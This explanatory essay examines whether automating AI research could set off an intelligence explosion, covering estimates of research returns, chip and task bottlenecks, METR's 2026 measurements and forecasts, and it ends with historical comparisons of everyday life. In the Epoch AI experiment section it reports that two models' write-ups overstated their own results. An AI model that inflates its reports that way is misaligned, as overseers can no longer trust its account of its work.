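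Even if *r* is below 1, automation could cause a large one-off jump in the pace of progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That equals the daily work of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty, compared with the few thousand people that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company devotes all of this capacity to research.

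### Current estimates of *r*

In steady conditions, technology grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the first growth rate by the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these factors give growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

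The first three rows of the table are from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) and have 90% ranges. The other two rows have 95% ranges. Ege Erdil and colleagues made the chess estimate in 2024.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
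| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, also concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

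Chan and colleagues worked out what the first three estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

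However, a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which should keep λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is not very different. The more serious question is whether *r* is above 1.

The data are poor. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, which depends on where they draw the field's boundary. AI companies were also rapidly adding chips throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the chips. In one set of tests that Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and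 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining gain was only 2.6-fold in eleven years, which would put *r* at about 0.1.

That figure is too pessimistic, because a company with a large, fixed stock of chips could still benefit from new ideas that work best at large scale. But it shows how much the answer depends on how researchers measure efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

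Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If he is right, counting a smarter AI as many ordinary ones could understate the value of gains in ability.

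### Several loops at once

AI could help to produce more than better software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an "innovation network", in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps to design chips. A second loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

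Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the amount of progress made each year by 0.7% in that field and 0.4% in the other. Neither field could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so both accelerate. In a larger network, the equivalent of this 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of a table listing how strongly each input affects the growth of every input, including itself, and growth accelerates if that eigenvalue is above 1.

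In a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that software research was fully automated, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. This shows how strong the loops could be, but it doesn't forecast when companies will manage to automate software research. The result matters to the dispute over *r* mainly because it shows that software research may not need an *r* above 1 by itself.

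The economic loop is also slower. Software engineers can start using a better program the same day, but a company that earns more money from AI has to wait for someone to build the chips and power stations it wants to buy.

### Why the length of each round matters

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if each small improvement sped up research the moment someone found it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of each round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

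Suppose every round takes six months, however capable the AI becomes. There are 20 rounds in ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, or after any other number of years. Growth could still be super-exponential. If capability were squared in each round, it would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years, and its doubling time would shrink towards zero.

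A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some definite date. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work that keeps computers doubling in speed. Each doubling makes the AI researchers work twice as fast, so they need only half as long for the next. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

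2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Solomonoff's example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling under Moore's law has taken roughly 15% more researchers than the last. Correcting for this lengthens the example's four years to about 4.7. The example would fail only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last. A more serious problem is that chip factories would still take time to build, however fast the researchers worked.

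The table compares Solomonoff's case with two others. In one, the first round takes 2 years, the second 2/2 years, the third 2/3 and the fourth 2/4. In the other, rounds halve in length until they take three months, then stay at that length.

| Rounds completed | Years elapsed, Solomonoff's case | Years elapsed, round *n* takes 2/*n* years | Years elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
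| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 5.9 | 5.25 |
| 100 | Just under 4 | 10.4 | 27.75 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | Never | Never |

In the middle case, generation time approaches zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

Ord's theorem states that growth in rounds reaches a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
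2. The improvements add up to infinity.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet. Adding one unit of capability per round is enough, but adding a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on is not, because those gains never total more than one unit. The first condition is much harder to meet, and no improvement per round, however large, makes up for failing it. In Ord's example, if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. If it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a year, there is a singularity even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

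Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but the gains probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default, although the standard equations had made it look like a rare exception.

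He expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first, assuming each round still improves the AI by the same percentage. Finally, progress levels off as the AI approaches some limit.

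This also casts doubt on the details of the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but the training run, the longest part of building a new model, can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, researchers would have to shorten training considerably, fit several doublings into each new model, or find most of the gains without retraining. Forethought considers shorter training plausible, since more efficient methods have historically let researchers train a model of a given quality with less computation. But companies have tended to use such savings to train better models, not just to finish sooner.

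Ord's result makes it less likely that growth will become infinite, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on that. He points out that research running steadily at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress every year. A curve can also reach infinity without anything strange happening. For example, when a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%.

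### Not enough chips for experiments

Ideas for better AI usually need testing, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work besides final training runs. Twenty million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

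*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out two conditions for an explosion. AI improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and researchers' thinking has to substitute well for computing power, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from staff numbers, wages and chip prices at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. The elasticity is about 2.6 if what matters is the total computing power available for experiments, in which case extra thinking can make up for having fewer chips. It is about zero if what matters is the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, in which case extra thinking is almost useless without extra chips.

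Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 200 of the same kind. But the company will use the same software to train a model that is effectively twice as large. If it has to test ideas at close to that new size, it can again run only about 100 experiments. Efficiency gains alone therefore don't remove the bottleneck, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

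The central disagreement is over how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small tests, and AI might learn to make better ones, but nobody has shown how good these predictions can get. Until someone does, the shortage of chips seems the best reason to doubt that software alone can cause an explosion.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress after 2028. But models can also learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Much AI research can be checked this way, because an AI can change a program and see whether it trains faster. A computer often can't check results in biology, which may have to be tested in a laboratory or on a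 patient.

### The tasks that AI can't do

If AI can do only some research tasks, the people doing the rest will limit how fast research can go. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones shows that the gain from making AI slightly better depends on its share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on AI and other machines, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 4%. As the machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend relatively more on the tasks that still require people, so the machines' share of spending falls and each further improvement in them speeds up progress by less.

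Tadepalli gives a formula for the maximum increase in research effort if AI had unlimited computing power but could do only some of the tasks. The table applies it to two cases. In the first, doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. In the second, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the main value Tadepalli uses.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum increase, no substitution | Maximum increase, elasticity of 0.61 |
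|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | About 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | About 130,000-fold |

Narayanan's limit on how much programmers can gain comes from the first kind of arithmetic. Such limits are real, but they rise steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

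Tadepalli tried to measure whether it does. In his model, AI has to become more efficient and learn new tasks at the same time. If it only becomes more efficient, people remain the bottleneck. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns ratio, and both ratios have to be above 1.

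Tadepalli's central estimates of the two ratios are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, though the 95% range for the second runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible values of his inputs. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the input ranges he chose and on the model being right.

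The estimate for the range of tasks relies on AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From a set of 96 tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This treats long tasks as harder versions of short ones. If some research depends on a kind of judgement that AI lacks, a longer time horizon won't supply it. Tadepalli's model also omits the computing power that experiments need, so the 49% figure doesn't account for the bottleneck with the best evidence.

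### Slow work and final limits

AI could also speed up some parts of AI research without speeding up the whole. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by just under half and can barely fall further. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the part that AI can't help with. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

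Explosive progress inside AI companies might not spread far outside them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could improve much faster than the broad ones, transforming AI while the world economy changed only gradually.

Every version of the loop must eventually run into physical limits, at which point *r* falls below 1. Ord lists several other limits that AI could reach first, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and gaps in the available training data. Because these limits would stop progress at different levels, two explosions could end with AI of different capability. A limit is a weak objection to an explosion unless it is close, since growth could stop at a thousand times today's efficiency and still have changed a great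 deal.

### How strong the loop is now

An *r* above 1 implies acceleration only if AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, better AI increases only part of the total research effort, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents.

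On that estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. But they also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

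## What measurements of AI show up to the end of 2026

Engineers' impressions are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. Tests of the models go back to 2019, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic shared some figures on their own research with outsiders.

### How long a task a model can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measurement. It hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed at short ones and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

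A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

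In March 2025 a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. METR's first study had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth in a year.

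The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and runs for 20 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 4.75 | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

Progress was clearly faster than the old trend. But the two endpoints imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, not 3.6, and comparing them is unreliable because they come from different sets of tasks. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon on the new tasks were 34 minutes instead of an hour, the same calculation would give 3.6 months.

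Shifts of that size do happen. When METR (2026) expanded its tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend got steeper although the models hadn't changed:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
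| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks were unreliable.

The table also suggests that the doubling time may have stopped shrinking. Models released in 2024 and 2025 already had a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, the same as METR reported in November 2026. On the revised tasks they were improving even faster. A single speed-up around 2024, with steady exponential growth before and after it, would fit these figures at least as well as continuous acceleration. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI looked for such a change and found a speed-up on three of its four measures. It linked this to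 the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

### The same models at work

METR's tasks are less messy than real work because they come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside two companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark for the same success rate are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than someone who already knows the code.

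Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmark. That depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents finished research tasks unaided:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. So agents are taking on longer jobs almost as fast as the benchmark suggests, but the jobs a researcher can hand over without checking the result have hardly grown longer. Narayanan's tests showed a similar gap between accuracy and reliability.

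These rates could understate progress. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

### Can AI do AI research?

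Two experiments in 2026 tested models on whole pieces of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their scores are little evidence that they could have invented it.

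Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. One training method and two papers are a tiny sample, but the pattern of competent engineering and weak research fits METR's newer tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

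Companies still use agents heavily. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. According to iXBT, the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, up from 0.5 earlier, with eight hours of continuous running counted as one workday. These figures measure running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. OpenAI's staff said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ones.

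OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024. If the extra agent time were worth as much as extra researchers, the speedup should be much larger.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast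 as before.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop Good described has begun to matter. It is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster-growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight, and faster work by one person needn't speed up the company by the same amount.

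### A season of theorems

Mathematics changed more visibly than any other field in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It solved or made progress on 372, roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196* (2026).

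This is a clear break from the steady progress of human mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and mathematicians don't have to build anything or wait for an experiment. A sudden rise in the number of theorems is therefore weak evidence of how soon progress in batteries or drugs will speed up.

### How soon could an observer tell?

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long an observer would need to notice a self-sustaining acceleration if one had begun. In its model, new ideas arrive at random moments and each improves AI software by the same percentage. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steady, but each idea raises the rate a little if progress is accelerating. The observer counts ideas, notes the waiting times between them, and decides which case is true, with at most a 5%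 chance of error either way.

When each idea has only a small effect, the number of ideas the observer needs is about

3.19 / *k*<sup>2/3</sup>

where *k* is the proportional rise in the rate that one idea causes. The power of two-thirds helps the observer. Small rises accumulate, so the later waiting times differ more and more from the steady case, and the total evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas. If each idea has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs only four times as many.

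For a worked case, take ideas that each improve software by 1%. With the estimates from Chan and colleagues (λ − β = 0.39), each one raises the rate of new ideas by about 0.39%, so *k* is 0.0039. The formula gives about 129 ideas, and the exact answer is 130. If software quality is doubling every 4.5 months at the start, those 130 ideas would take 8.4 months on average in the steady case but only 6.6 in the accelerating one. At that point the model has about ten months left before it reaches infinity. Bigger, rarer ideas leave less warning:

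| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time if steady | Average time if accelerating | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 8.4 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 18.6 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 40.5 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 75 months | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Li and colleagues present these as illustrations of the mathematics and warn against using them as forecasts. They also assume a best case, in which the observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. An observer who didn't know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas. The public sees a handful of model releases a year, which is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one. The horizon has doubled fewer than five times since March 2025,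 so if each doubling counted as one idea, the record would be about half as long as the observer needs.

The test also allows only two possibilities, and a single jump in pace, like the one reasoning models seem to have caused, fits neither. An observer who had ruled out such a jump in advance could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### Forecasts and their record

Most forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by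 Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as her middle range. Seven weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. The best score in November was 27 hours, on different tasks, so her original forecast looks fairly accurate.

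METR's findings at Anthropic surprised people too. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Several prominent forecasters then moved their predictions to earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

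Broader surveys give later dates, but they ask about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) asked its own staff and American adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

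| Who | When asked | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, assuming it happens this century) |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, same assumption) |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| American adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it |
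| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |

Much of the spread in the forecast dates comes from differences between the questions. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher in 2045, because making one discovery doesn't require it to be good at every occupation. The experts and superforecasters also answered before the autumn's results. They have mostly underestimated revenue and test scores, which suggests that their dates should be earlier, but we can't tell by how much because nobody can yet score a forecast about every occupation.

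### AI alone, or technology at large

The measurements show a real but narrow acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have deliberately trained their models to improve. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth rose towards Anthropic's rate as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The figures would therefore show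 an acceleration even if neither company's growth had sped up. Christiano expects a fast-growing sector to take over an economy in the same way, but AI is still at an early stage of that process, and American output per hour is growing no faster than its average since 1947.

The evidence so far shows a sharp speed-up in AI, software and mathematics, but none in technology as a whole. Good's mechanism would produce this order, because an AI that improves AI research would change its own field first. But the same pattern would appear if AI stayed good mainly at work that computers can check. Results from fields where people must build and test things will distinguish the two explanations, once AI has had time to affect those fields.

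## How different the world becomes within one lifetime

Some writers ask how lost a person would be after moving from one period to another, because growth rates and test scores give little idea of what a change is like to live through. Our World in Data points out that for most of the past, people grew old with the tools they had known as children. But many people alive for the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 also saw astronauts land on the Moon 66 years later.

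### The traveller who dies of shock

In a 2015 essay that Gizmodo reprinted, the blogger Tim Urban imagined bringing a man from 1750 to the present. The man sees cars, hears music that someone played fifty years ago, and watches a phone show his own position on a map. Urban thinks the shock might kill him. If the man then brought someone from 1500 to 1750, that person would be surprised but would survive. To shock someone to death, he would have to fetch a forager from about 12,000 BC, who had never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. For the same effect, the forager would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who didn't know fire or language.

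Enough progress to shock a time traveler to death took over 100,000 years among foragers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and 265 years from 1750. The wait shrank about 8-fold and then about 45-fold. If it shrank 8-fold again, the next wait would last 32 years and end in 2047. If it shrank 45-fold, it would last six years and end in 2021. Urban suggested 2030, based on Kurzweil's estimates of progress. Those estimates imply that the years from 2000 to 2021 brought twice as much progress as the whole twentieth century, but it is hard to name anything from those years that changed daily life as much as electricity, cars and antibiotics did.

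The dates of farming, cities and steam engines rest on evidence, but Urban's view of how much novelty a person could stand is intuition. Knowledge at Wharton, describing a later talk in which George Washington was the traveller, calls his unit of progress "tongue-in-cheek but not entirely". His figure for foragers is also shaky, because human ancestors controlled fire about a million years ago and the forager might have to go back ten times as far as Urban's minimum.

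Some people make a milder version of the journey in real life. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. People from such places move to modern cities and cope, although they have usually already heard of cars and telephones.

A more serious problem is that Urban ended the last journey in 2015 only because he was writing then. The shock of seeing 1915, with its trains, telephones, electric lights and aeroplanes, might also have killed a man from 1750. If so, the time needed for a fatal shock had already fallen to 165 years by 1915, and the thought experiment can't show whether change has sped up or slowed down since.

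Urban compares two recent periods using the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager from 1985 visits 1955. He argues that a teenager from 2015 would feel more out of place in 1985, without the internet or a mobile phone, than the film's teenager did in 1955. Those are both information technologies, and economists who looked at the rest of the home reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### An American home before and after 1950

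In *'Futurism' is in the past*, a 2016 review of Gordon's history of American growth, the economist Paul Krugman argues that we would find a city apartment from the 1940s "basically functional". It had indoor plumbing, a gas cooker, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone. We would be annoyed at the lack of television and internet, but not horrified.

According to Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, nearly 90 kg a day. The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century’s most disruptive technologies* (2015) cites estimates that cooking, laundry and cleaning took 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1970.

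The percentages below are Gordon's, as reported in NC Spin's *You decide*.

| Part of life | 1900 to 1950 | Since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Homes with electricity: 0% to 90% | More appliances |
| Water | Homes with indoor plumbing: 15% to 70% | Plumbing in most remaining homes |
| Temperature | Homes with central heating: 0% to 50% | Air conditioning |
| Kitchen | Refrigerators, gas cookers | Dishwashers, waste disposers, microwave ovens |
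| Travel | Households with access to a car: 0% to 75% | Jet airliners, interstate highways |
| News and entertainment | Homes with a radio: 0% to 100% | Television, computers, the internet, smartphones |

The United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million three decades later (Gordon, 2016, *The end of economic growth*).

Kitchens have changed especially little. Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011) quotes the economic historian Alexander Field, who found no revolutionary kitchen appliances in eighty years apart from the three in the table. Athwart History's *Krugman and Stross* (2009) quotes a conversation in which Krugman said that a cook from the 1950s might just manage in a kitchen from 1909, while a cook from 1909 would be hopeless in one from 1859. He put the big change between 1840 and the 1920s, so its timing is disputed even among those who think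 it is over.

The economist Lawrence Summers, in *Will our children really not know economic growth?*, makes the same comparison with his own family. His grandmother, born around 1900, would have been "at sea" if she had returned to her childhood home, but he would miss relatively little if he returned to his. David Henderson, an economist four years older than Summers, replied on Econlib with ten things he would miss from his family's 1967 home in Manitoba. Several of them, including a clothes dryer, a dishwasher and a second bathroom, already existed in 1967, but his family didn't have them. Henderson's previous home had no running water until he was about seven, in the 1950s.

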